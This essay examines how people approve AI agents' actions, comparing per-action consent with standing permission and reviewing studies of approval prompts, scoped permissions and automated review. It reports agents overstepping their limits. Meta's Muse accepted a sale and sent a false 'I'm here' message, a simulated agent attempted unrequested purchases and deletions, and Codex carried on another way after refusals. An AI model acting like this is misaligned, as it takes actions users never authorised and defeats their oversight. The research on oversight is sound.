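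In Janus, the signature on an answer covers the yes or no but not the facts on the approver's screen, so it would still be valid if somebody had tampered with the screen. This is a good reason to save a copy of the screen and include it in what the representative signs.

Even a complete receipt shows only that the representative had the right information and clicked, not that they read the budget or understood a certification. The program could record how long they had each attachment open, but someone may leave a document open for ten minutes while they answer the phone. The declaration taxpayers sign on IRS Form 8879 makes it harder for them to claim later that they never looked at the return, but it doesn't prove they did.

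## Consent to one submission compared with standing permission

The fingerprint and the receipt both depend on the representative approving each application separately. A research office that sends hundreds of applications a year might prefer to decide once, in January, that its agent may submit anything that passes the portal's checks. The office would then be giving standing permission for every application that fits a description, including ones nobody has thought of yet, instead of consenting to each application with its contents fixed.

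### The keyboard sale

Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator, ran into the difference between one-time consent and standing permission in late September 2026, when he let Meta's agent, Muse, sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. According to the Los Angeles Times article *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), Muse agreed on a deal without telling him and gave the buyer his home address. When the buyer turned up late at night, Muse wrote "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb was out.

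Early coverage, such as TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*, reported that Muse had shared the address without permission. Robb later reviewed the records with Meta and found that he had allowed more than he realised. Muse had offered him a choice between one-time and lasting permission to message buyers, and he had picked "Allow Always", according to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, a Czech report. The messages followed a template with the pickup address he had entered. He had still expected Muse to ask him before it accepted an offer.

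Robb had given Muse general permission to send messages, but sending a message can mean accepting a price, revealing an address or claiming that somebody is at home. If Muse had asked him before sending each message, he would have seen "Yep, I'm here!" while he was somewhere else. Meta said its review found no breach of the privacy rules. That may well be true, but a rule gives little protection to a user who has misunderstood what it covers.

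Muse also seems to have suggested to a buyer that Robb would take $100 less for another item than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged the error. Narrower permission to send messages would not have prevented it unless the software also enforced the minimum price.

The table compares the two kinds of consent for a form.

| | Per-action consent | Standing permission |
|---|---|---|
| What the person knows when agreeing | The finished form, with every value and attachment | A description of the kind of form |
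| Scope | One submission to one recipient | Every submission that fits the description |
| Duration | Until the agent submits the form or its contents change | Until it expires or someone revokes it |
| Revocation | The person can refuse each form before it goes out | The person can stop future submissions, if they remember the permission exists |
| Effort | One review per submission | One decision at the start, plus any later checks on how the agent uses it |

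Neither kind of consent lets the person undo a form that has already gone out. Robb largely disconnected Muse from his apps afterwards, but the buyer still had his address. Per-action consent gives the person a chance to refuse every time, whereas someone who has given standing permission may learn of a problem only from its consequences.

### When asking is worth the time

Whether to ask about a given form depends mainly on four quantities:

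- *q*, the chance that the form contains a serious error
- *d*, the chance that the reviewer catches the error
- *L*, the loss if the error goes out
- *c*, the cost of asking, including the time to read the form

If nobody reviews the form, the expected loss is *q* × *L*. With a review, the reviewer still misses a share of the errors, 1 − *d*, so the expected cost is *c* + *q* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Asking is the cheaper option when

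*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose, for illustration, that one in 20 of the laboratory's finished grant applications has a serious error, the representative's review catches 60% of these, and each missed error wastes 40 hours of the team's work. The review then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × 40 = 1.2 hours per application. It takes 20 minutes, so it is worth doing.

For a newsletter sign-up with the same error and detection rates, the loss might be 0.1 hours, the six minutes needed to unsubscribe and sign up again. Asking would save 0.003 hours, or about 11 seconds. Finding the request, reading it and returning to other work would probably take longer.

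The result for the grant application depends heavily on *d*:

| Chance that the representative catches the error | Average time saved by asking | Worth a 20-minute review? |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72 minutes | Yes |
| 30% | 36 minutes | Yes |
| 17% | 20 minutes | It roughly breaks even |
| 10% | 12 minutes | No |

If the representative catches only one error in ten, the review is not worthwhile by this test. But without a review, the application would still have an expected loss of two hours, so improving the review would usually make more sense than dropping it. A list of changes might help the representative catch more errors.

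People who catch few errors may also spend little time looking, which lowers *c*. Suppose the representative approves each application in five seconds and catches one error in 100. This saves 72 seconds on average, so the quick approval passes the test even though 99% of the errors still go out. The test only shows whether asking is better than not asking. To choose between two kinds of review, the office should compare how much time each saves after subtracting the time it takes. The careful review has a net saving of 52 minutes per application, and the quick approval about one minute.

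The formula omits the loss when a reviewer wrongly refuses a good application. *L* should also include losses to other people, such as the buyer who, according to TechRadar, drove half an hour to Robb's home for nothing. Some losses, such as liability for a false certification, are hard to express in hours. If the law or the recipient requires a person's signature, the university needs it however low *q* is.

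### Yan's comparison of three designs

The test treats *d* as a fixed number, but *d* may depend on how the software asks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three ways of supervising the same agent. Yan recruited US residents through a paid testing service, excluded software industry workers, and had 113 participants left after applying preregistered criteria. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, an airport trip and travel planning, which typically took about 11 minutes.

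The agent attempted 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach. The agent tried to:

- call the airport to confirm the flight
- buy $12 travel insurance
- buy a $25 lounge pass
- permanently delete an old work timesheet
- read recent bank transactions
- read private messages
- post publicly that the user was travelling

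In the per-action group, 34 participants allowed or denied each action. In the automated-review group, a model handled eight required actions by itself and sent the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the 44 participants.

The remaining 35 people set standing rules before the day began. They chose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five routine actions, such as searching the inbox for trip confirmations, fell outside these categories and ran without a prompt.

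| Design | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Total time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automated review | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

After adjusting for the action and the order of events, Yan estimates that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval, with a 95% interval from 8.1 to 32.1. Standing rules blocked 14.5 percentage points less overreach than automated review, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The agent completed most of the required actions under all three designs.

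Standing rules saved each person seven prompts but may not have saved time. The adjusted estimate is a saving of about 13 seconds compared with per-action approval, with an interval from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. The savings might add up over a longer period, since people set the rules only once.

The rules gave weak protection mainly because most of them neither allowed nor forbade anything in advance. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "allow" for 10 and "never" for 16. Nearly half chose "ask" for all four categories.

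The agent attempted 245 acts of overreach in this group. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. Participants were prompted about the other 199 and approved 133, which made up most of the 148 that went ahead.

When asked about access to private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never", though "never" would have worked better. Both attempts to access private information in the simulation were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without affecting the required tasks. Choosing "ask" was still reasonable, because participants didn't know what the agent would try. The research office would be in a similar position in January.

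#### How often per-action approval failed

The per-action group did better, but still approved 96 of 238 acts of overreach (40.3%). A typical participant approved almost three of the seven.

Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Yan counts an action as overreach if the day's tasks didn't require it, but a user may be glad of an offer they hadn't asked for. Of the 34 people, 30 let the agent call the airport, which seems harmless. Excluding that call, the group approved 66 of 204 such actions, or 32%. These included reading bank transactions and deleting the timesheet, each approved by 12 people, which are harder to explain as offers the users welcomed.

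There is also some evidence that people approved actions they had said they didn't want. Before the simulation, participants judged examples of each kind of action. During it, people in the standing-rules group received 56 prompts about kinds of overreach they had earlier answered "never" to, and they approved 24. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons once they saw the details, but Yan did not ask why.

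The per-action group's 60% blocking rate happens to match the value of *d* in the grant example, but it doesn't support using that value for a real application. Yan's participants read a one-line description such as "Read your private messages" and decided whether that action was part of the task. A representative has to find one wrong salary in dozens of pages, which is probably harder, although the representative knows the job and has something at stake.

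#### Why the standing-rules group approved more

People with standing rules approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the per-action group. Part of this gap could arise because cautious people who chose "never" for a category were no longer asked about it, so more of the remaining prompts went to permissive people.

This can't explain the whole gap. Even if participants had been prompted about every action that a "never" rule blocked, and had refused each one, the group's approval rate would have been 58%. Perhaps participants felt that their rules were protecting them, and so read the prompts less carefully. Like the other two groups, they reported feeling highly in control, although they blocked the least overreach. But Yan's data can't show whether that feeling caused any approvals.

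#### What the comparison leaves open

The three designs differed in when people made decisions, how broad those decisions were and how many prompts followed, so Yan can't say which of these made the difference. A system with more specific rules, such as "never spend more than $20 on something I didn't ask for", might have done much better than one with four broad categories.

The study also provides little evidence about standing permission as a final decision, because participants rarely gave it. When their rules made the final decision, those rules blocked 31 of 46 acts of overreach (67%). That is slightly better than per-action approval, but the people who chose firm rules may have been more cautious.

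Recruitment is another weakness. Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more people only for standing rules because that group was too small. In the original random sample, standing rules did even worse, blocking 25 points less overreach than per-action approval. That estimate is imprecise because the standing-rules group had only 16 people, but the later recruits evidently didn't cause the effect.

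Nobody in the simulation could lose money or a job. More than a third of the agent's actions were overreach, but none of the actions involved submitting a certified form. An 11-minute session can't show whether people who answered the same question for a month would replace "ask" with firmer rules or start approving everything.

Yan also decided in advance which category each action belonged to. A real product has to classify actions itself, and a mistake can keep a rule from applying when the user expects it to. In a separate test, Yan had a model classify 120 software tools, including many deliberately difficult ones, from their names and descriptions. In simulations of "never" rules, the model's classifications let through 14% of the tools that the rules should have blocked. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced this only to 11%, because the model was confident about most of its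 mistakes.

Yan suggests showing users which actions they will have to approve under an "ask" rule before they choose it. After several similar approvals, software could also propose a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient. For reversible actions, it could start a countdown and go ahead unless the user cancels. This would suit a calendar entry but not a grant application, where silence shouldn't count as consent.

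### Permissions with narrower limits

Several recent systems add options between "Allow once" and "Always allow", so that a lasting permission covers less.

#### ConLeash

ConLeash is experimental software that limits an approval to part of what a tool can do. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to answer a customer's question, and the agent tries to search for prices. With an ordinary "Always allow", the search tool could later search the user's whole home directory without further approval. ConLeash instead offers to allow searches only in the sales folder.

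ConLeash describes each request by four properties: where the data comes from, where it is going, how sensitive it is, and what effect the action has. Each approval sets a boundary on all four. A new request within an approved boundary goes ahead without a prompt. Otherwise, ConLeash prompts the user. Permission to read the sales folder therefore doesn't cover deleting a file there, which has a different effect, or reading a file elsewhere, which has a different source.

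The user can also set prohibitions that override every approval, such as "never send files outside /project/ to external recipients". ConLeash tracks where data came from, so this rule still applies if the agent compresses a file and then tries to email the archive. A similar rule could keep the partner's unpublished results out of the laboratory's application, even if the agent had turned them into a chart, as long as the software recognised the chart's source.

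Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 action sequences they had assembled. It allowed 98.3% of harmless actions without asking and caught 99.4% of those that went beyond an earlier approval. In 50 real agent sessions, it caught 278 of 291 such actions (95.5%), which is probably a better guide to everyday use.

Sixteen people also tried both ConLeash and ordinary prompts. They gave lasting permission 3.5 times as often when ConLeash limited its scope, and 15 of them preferred ConLeash. This suggests that people are more willing to decide in advance when the decision is narrow, which may be why so many of Yan's participants chose "ask" for broad categories. But a preference among 16 people doesn't show that their permissions were safe, and setting the right boundaries matters more if people give lasting permission more often.

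For a form, a boundary can restrict which folder the agent attaches files from and which portal it sends them to, but it can't ensure that the budget is correct. If both budget files are in the permitted folder, the agent can attach the wrong one without crossing any boundary.

#### AC4A

AC4A ("access control for agents"), a research system by Sharma and Grossman (2026), defines a permission as a resource plus an action. For example, a user might let an agent read October's calendar but create events only on 15 October. Sharma and Grossman designed it both for agents that use websites through a browser and for those that communicate with other programs directly.

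When the agent attempts an action, AC4A works out which permissions the action needs, subtracts those the agent has, and blocks the action if any remain. For example, an agent with permission to change events only in October can't carry out an action that changes events in both October and November.

In AC4A, each software application defines its own actions, so a grants portal could make "submit" separate from "write". The laboratory could then let its agent edit one workspace until Friday without letting it submit anything. An account without submission rights would also stop the agent from submitting, but an AC4A permission can cover a single grant application rather than everything the account can edit. The portal's developers would first have to identify which buttons and requests belong to which permission, and AC4A depends on them to get this right.

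Sharma and Grossman point out that access control can ensure that an agent's action is permitted, but not that it is correct. It also can't help if the user forgets to set a restriction. If Robb had used such a system and granted "send messages" without a separate permission for accepting offers, the buyer might still have come to his door.

#### Approving a purchase or its limits

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by agents, has separate procedures for the two kinds of consent. Google donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards, and released version 0.2 on 28 April 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. Version 0.2 was still the version in the documentation in late August.

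In the "Human Present" mode of AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the user sees the finished order and approves both the order and the payment. In the "Human Not Present" mode, the user approves limits, and the agent later chooses an order that fits them. Each approval produces a mandate, a digitally signed record that the merchant or payment company can check. A mandate is "closed" if it refers to one finished order and "open" if it contains only the limits.

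AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets near the stage for at most $1,000, as soon as they go on sale. The agent must first tell the user what it thinks it should buy, and the user confirms this, for instance with a fingerprint. The mandate can also list permitted merchants and items. One example mandate requires one pair of shoes, in either of two styles, and a particular pair of socks, so an order for both pairs of shoes would fail.

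The merchant has to check the final order against these limits with ordinary code, not a language model. If the merchant is unsure what the user wants, it can bring the user back to approve the order personally. This safeguard is sensible because the user may have left out something that only becomes obvious when the merchant tries to fill the order.

An open mandate is much narrower than the "Allow Always" that Robb chose. The user approves limits in advance, but the agent can make only one purchase within them and may try again only after an order is rejected. AP2 also recommends that the mandate expire as soon as the agent can reasonably finish the task, and a sample in the documentation lasts one hour.

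A research office's representative could authorize an agent in advance to make one submission to one funding call, before Friday at five, with a budget of at most $250,000. Software could check those limits, but not whether the project description is accurate or the university can keep its promises. A concert ticket is easier to approve in advance because the buyer mostly cares about the price, the date and the seat, which software can check.

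### Which forms suit standing permission

Standing permission works best for forms that people submit often, that vary little and that are easy to correct. Suppose the laboratory's agent books a shared microscope every week through an online form. Assume that 2% of its bookings are wrong, that a reviewer would catch 60% of the errors and that each error takes 15 minutes to fix. Asking for approval would then save an average of about 11 seconds of corrections per booking. If each request takes a minute to answer, the laboratory would spend 50 minutes a year approving 50 bookings to save nine minutes of corrections.

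After 50 bookings, the laboratory would also have a record of how often the agent gets them wrong, so it wouldn't have to guess. Fewer requests for approval would also mean fewer interruptions for people who may have a grant application to read.

The main danger of standing permission is that the agent repeats the same mistake. If a laboratory lets an agent book microscope time and the agent misreads the calendar, it might book the wrong day every week until a colleague complains. The laboratory can limit this by restricting the permission to one microscope and one booking a week, letting it expire at the end of term, and having someone check the bookings every month. This still takes much less time than approving each booking.

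Standing permission suits a certified grant application poorly, mainly because the applicant's representative vouches for facts. A representative who gives permission in January can't know whether an October application will be accurate, because it doesn't exist yet. They could trust the agent to be right, but they must certify the application to the best of their own knowledge. A power of attorney can authorize someone in advance to sign for another person, but the signer can still read the finished document.

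The time saved is also small for an individual investigator. Under NIH's cap of six applications a year, skipping a 20-minute review of each would save two hours. An office that handles 300 applications would save 100 hours, but with the illustrative numbers above, those reviews prevent 360 hours of losses. Because the office does the reviewing and most of the losses would fall on the laboratories, the office might favour standing permission even though the university as a whole would lose more hours than it saved.

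A certified form isn't suitable for standing permission just because it is submitted regularly. An agent could accurately copy last year's declaration that nothing has changed, but the declaration would be false if a colleague had joined a foreign recruitment programme in the spring. Somebody has to check whether the statement is still true before the agent sends it.

The laboratory can keep the standing permission its rule gives for most of the work of preparing a certified application, because the team can correct mistakes before the representative submits it.

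## Whether people check before they approve

An approval gate catches a wrong budget only if somebody checks the budget, and the strongest objection to gates is that people approve without checking. In the experiments described earlier, Yan's participants approved 40% of the agent's overreach even when they judged each action separately, and Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved between 24% and 55% of unsafe requests, depending on the screen. No participant had to judge more than 18 requests, and someone who answers them all day might do worse.

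Approving without checking is older than AI agents. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) tested 12 versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Fewer people agreed when the wording was polite or the buttons made the choice look voluntary, although social psychologists had found that politeness makes people more willing to comply. Böhme and Köpsell's explanation was that people had clicked through so many software licence agreements that they had formed a habit of blindly accepting anything that looked like one, and the polite versions looked less like one.

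### Approval rates in coding agents

Most of the evidence about agents comes from programming, where an agent may ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%.

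A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97. To find out whether people notice the other three, someone has to plant a harmful command and see whether they approve it.

In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

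These testers had no project of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. The people who got through 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers from the start, so repetition might not explain the whole decline. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace these prompts with automated review. Even so, 13.6% is so low that real users could catch several times as many dangerous commands and still miss most of them.

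Many users choose not to be asked for approval at all. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions do so in more than 40%, according to Anthropic figures released in February 2026 and reported by The Decoder. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, at about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Some of them have presumably moved from approving every step to watching the agent and intervening.

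Since August, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used automated review unless the user has chosen otherwise. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. A research office that relies on an agent's approval prompts should therefore check its settings after each update.

### What happens when nobody is asked

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing access to files, posted between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, such as an erased drive. The rest described an attack that would work or a weakness that had not yet hurt anyone.

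The user's review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do (a few reports involved both). For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever that file contains. Similarly, a bare "Submit application?" prompt doesn't show the signer what the application contains.

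The reports can't show how often automatic approval leads to damage, because people rarely post about sessions in which nothing went wrong. They also can't show that a prompt would have saved the files in those 80 cases, since Anthropic's test suggests that many of the users would have approved the command anyway.

### How practitioners describe their own habits

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Because these figures are self-reported, they probably overstate how carefully people check.

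However, 76.6% of them check a request more closely if the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% do so if the request is unexpected. These habits are sensible, but they would not help much with a wrong budget file, because the representative expects a request to submit on Friday afternoon and nothing about it looks unusual.

People check less when they are short of time. One interviewee said that with three hours to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything." Another often approves requests without much thought when in a rush. Grant applications tend to reach the representative close to the deadline.

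### From coding prompts to a form sent a few times a year

Repetition won't wear down an investigator limited to six NIH applications a year the way it wears down a programmer. Claude Code users also refuse more often when the decision is larger. According to Anthropic, they reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Part of the gap must exist because a plan leaves more room for disagreement than a single command. But people evidently don't approve everything an agent shows them, and a finished application is more like a plan than a command.

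The authorized representative's position is closer to the programmer's. An office that handles 300 applications a year may send several on the same afternoon, all in the same format and most without problems. The investigator approves applications rarely and carefully, but that doesn't make the representative more careful.

Showing people few approval prompts also doesn't guarantee that they will find the error. Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, before many prompts could have tired them, though they may have brought a habit of approving from other work. People can also check diligently and still miss the error. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people overseeing agents whose work contained a defect that caused no visible failure. People ran tests and inspected the output without producing the evidence that would have exposed the defect.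 How often they found it varied a lot from task to task, but their confidence hardly changed.

The representative could fail in the same way by only adding up the budget, counting the pages and confirming the deadline. All three would be correct, but the technician's salary would still be wrong, and the representative could discover this only by checking the letter in which the laboratory agreed on the figure.

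The coding studies also have narrow samples. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 17 developers, 12 of them from one company, who mostly gave their agents small tasks. None of the studies tested people who sign grant applications. A signer knows the rules better than a paid tester knows somebody else's code, and has a reputation at stake, but has to find the error in dozens of pages instead of one line. Signers may catch more than 14% of errors, but the form's importance is not evidence that they catch most of them.

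### A better display can raise false confidence

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check a finished task, with 12 people in each. All three used Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype with the "action guard".

In the first study, people ran several tasks at once. In one task, the agent had to add a pizza to a shopping cart, and the participant added two side dishes. The agent's log listed three items, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. A signer who reads the agent's account of an application instead of the data to be submitted could make the same mistake.

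The researchers tested three other designs in the second study, then built a new interface for the last study. It listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, marking each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. Each item linked to the relevant step in the agent's record. Twelve employees of a large technology company each judged eight finished answers, four with the ordinary record and four with the new interface. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per answer.

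The counts in the table follow from the percentages and averages that the researchers published.

| | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average time when people missed an error | 252 seconds | 234 seconds |
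| Average confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People accepted just as many wrong answers with the new interface as with the ordinary record. The slight gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that people had rejected with the ordinary record. People caught errors faster with the new interface, but when they missed one, they were more confident that nothing was wrong. All these results are uncertain because there were only 12 participants. The interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence starts at about zero.

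Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that a column of green ticks reassured participants, which may explain their confidence. The researchers added the marks by hand to match the agent's reasoning, so participants saw a green tick even when the agent had wrongly counted a requirement as met. One participant accepted an answer because the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense.

An approval screen for the laboratory should therefore show "Budget matches justification ✓" only if ordinary code has compared the two totals, in which case it can also show both numbers. If only the agent has compared them, the screen should leave the item unticked and link to the two files.

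### Taking the blame without having control

Suppose the agency finds, two years into the grant, that the application overstated a salary. The university's inquiry starts with the representative because they approved the application. But the agent chose the file, the laboratory delivered the package an hour before the deadline, and the research office had given the representative 14 other applications to sign that afternoon.

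*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this position after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A person in a moral crumple zone takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had limited control over it, which protects the system and the people who designed and managed it.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators thought too much water was flowing and shut off pumps that should have helped cool the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and had kept the reactor running. Elish objects that public accounts treated the operators' actions as the main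 cause and neglected everyone who had set up the conditions, though she doesn't claim that the operators did nothing wrong.

If a university adds an approval click mainly so that someone is answerable for what the agent sends, the person who clicks becomes a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a system's failures despite having little control over them. The click then protects the university's leadership and the agent's developer more than it protects the funder.

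But a signer can be much better placed than a reactor operator. They can open any attachment, and the application doesn't change while they read it if the program has frozen the payload. A signer with enough time, the right information and the power to refuse has control, and it is fair to hold them responsible for errors that a reasonable reading would have caught.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) sets similar conditions for meaningful oversight. The person must see the right evidence before the action takes effect, have a basis for judgment that is independent of the agent, and be able to stop the action. The paper has no data from users, so these conditions are an untested design standard.

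The laboratory's representative might fail to meet them in three ways:

- **Time.** At 20 minutes each, 15 applications take five hours. If they all arrive after lunch on deadline day, nobody can read them properly.
- **Independent information.** If the representative can compare the budget only with the agent's own summary, they can find out whether the agent is consistent, but not whether it is right.
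- **Power to refuse.** The portal lets the representative refuse, but refusing at ten to five costs the laboratory its round, and the head of the laboratory may be far senior to the person refusing.

The university can fix all three problems by setting and enforcing an internal deadline, giving the representative access to the original documents, and promising in writing to support anyone who turns down a late or incomplete package. If it does none of this and still demands the signature, Elish's charge is justified.

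A refusal also has to stop the agent from pursuing the same goal another way. One practitioner in Salerno and colleagues' study refused several requests from Codex, which eventually stopped asking and carried on in a different way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still working within the limits. On Grants.gov, a refusal is final because the agent doesn't have the representative's role.

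### Remedies for careless approval

Of the four common remedies, asking less often has the strongest evidence. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, and several people told Salerno and colleagues that they had stopped reading because there were too many requests. Zhong and colleagues propose letting a coding agent work on provisional copies of files, so that the user reviews all the changes once at the end. In their tests on 112 routine tasks, this needed fewer interactions than the usual approach and succeeded as often.

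However, reducing the number of prompts doesn't make the remaining ones effective. Yan's participants blocked no more overreach with 10 prompts than with 18. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises another comparison, this one of methods for supervising agents that use computers. The choice of method affected how many problem actions people encountered more than how well they corrected them. Under the laboratory's rule, the representative already gets only one prompt per application, so the laboratory has little to gain from reducing prompts.

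A second remedy is to make the signer do something that requires reading. Before showing the agent's budget total, the screen could ask the representative to type the total the laboratory agreed on. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest them for future work but did not test any. The 2010 dialog experiment supports them only indirectly, by suggesting that people respond less automatically when a request looks unfamiliar.

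Where the representative gets the typed figure matters more than the act of typing it. If they copy the total from the agent's screen, the numbers will match even if the agent attached the wrong budget. If they take it from the budget that the laboratory signed off on Wednesday, a mismatch stops the submission. Ticking a box beside each figure is quicker, but a tired signer can easily tick every box without checking. Typing also protects only the figures the representative has to type. For the laboratory, these might be the total, the largest salary and the number of people listed as principal investigators, since an error in that last figure could use up a colleague's allowance.

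The case for a forced delay, such as a button that stays grey for a minute, is weaker. People under time pressure say they read less, but that doesn't mean people who are made to wait will read more. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study, participants who missed an error had spent about as long on the answer as those who caught one. A countdown just before the deadline would also use up some of the little time left. An internal deadline several days earlier gives representatives time to review the package, although some will still open it at the last moment.

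The fourth remedy is a second reviewer. If two people each catch 60% of serious errors independently, together they catch 84%, because only 16% (0.4 × 0.4) get past both. But two people who read the same summary will tend to miss the same errors, and each may check less carefully because the other is also checking, so it is better to give them different jobs. The investigator can check the science, the people and the agreed salaries, and the research office can check the budget rules and the promises in the form. NIH's rules already require both to sign, so the university would only have to specify what each signature covers.

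The second reviewer could also be a model. Anthropic's automated review blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands (89%), and the testers refused only six that it would have allowed. However, the planted commands were clearly dangerous. An earlier version of the review missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone further than an employee wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission for the action. A model checking the laboratory's application could misread Wednesday's "Looks good" in the same way. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes infrastructure changes themselves.

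For a grant application, a model would be most useful as an additional reader that flags conflicts, such as two different prices for the same microscope, before the representative starts reviewing. It should not report that everything else is fine, because that could have the same effect as the green ticks.

A research office can test which of these remedies works for its own staff by borrowing Anthropic's method and planting a known error, such as last year's salary, in a few practice applications that nobody can submit. Staff should know that such tests take place, but not which applications contain errors. If the representative finds two of ten planted errors, the office learns, before an agency finds a mistake, that the review needs more time or better information.

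## Where to place earlier checks in a long application

By the time the representative reviews the application on Friday, the agent has already made every choice in it. Suppose that on Monday the agent read last year's call, which allowed $250,000, missed this year's limit of $200,000, and built the whole application around a budget of $248,600. The representative notices at four o'clock on Friday. Dropping the $38,000 microscope would still leave the budget $10,600 over the limit, so somebody also has to cut a salary and rewrite the justification and the work plan within an hour. The laboratory will probably miss the round even though the representative caught the mistake, whereas a ten-minute check of the call on Monday would have prevented it.

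The mistakes that cause AI agents to fail often happen early. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced the causes of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The median mistake came 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the mistake and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the mistake before the run ended, but in most of those runs no agent acted on it. A language model did the tracing. The sample contains only failed runs, so it can't be used to estimate how often an early mistake does harm.

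*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) tested where to place checks by planting errors in a chain of AI agents that produced reports. It found that 60.7% of the errors survived with no check, 58.4% with one automatic check at the end, and 16.2% with the same check after every handoff. Part of this gap was built into the design, because no agent came after the end check to correct the errors it detected. Similarly, a representative who finds the wrong funding limit an hour before the deadline may have too little time to correct the application.

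Asking the agent to reconsider at the last moment is a poor substitute for an earlier check. *SEAM* (2026) paused agents on the final page of a booking and asked them whether to submit. When the reason not to book was on that page, the agents stopped in 29–45% of harmful tasks. When they had read it several steps earlier, in the email requesting the booking, they stopped in only 2–14%. The laboratory's agent would have read the funding limit on Monday, four days before it reached "Sign and Submit".

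### A model of when to check

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, developed a model that decides when an agent should pause for its user. They first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks, such as booking a hotel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Most followed the same pattern:

1. They confirmed the result by comparing it with what they had asked for.
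2. If it looked wrong, they diagnosed the problem by going through the agent's steps from the beginning until they found the first bad one.
3. They corrected the agent by telling it what to do instead.
4. They waited while the agent redid that step and everything after it.

Frequent checks add confirmation time, but less frequent ones leave more steps to diagnose and redo after an error. The model finds the schedule with the lowest expected total time, given the chance that the agent gets each step right and the time each part of the pattern takes. It assumes that after one wrong step all later steps are wrong until the user intervenes, and that a user who checks can tell whether the work is correct.

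Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i* and will next check after step *j*. The expected time to finish the task is then

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *confirm* + *P*(no error) × *V*(*j*) + Σ *P*(first error at *m*) × [*diagnose* + *correct* + *redo* + *V*(*m* − 1)]

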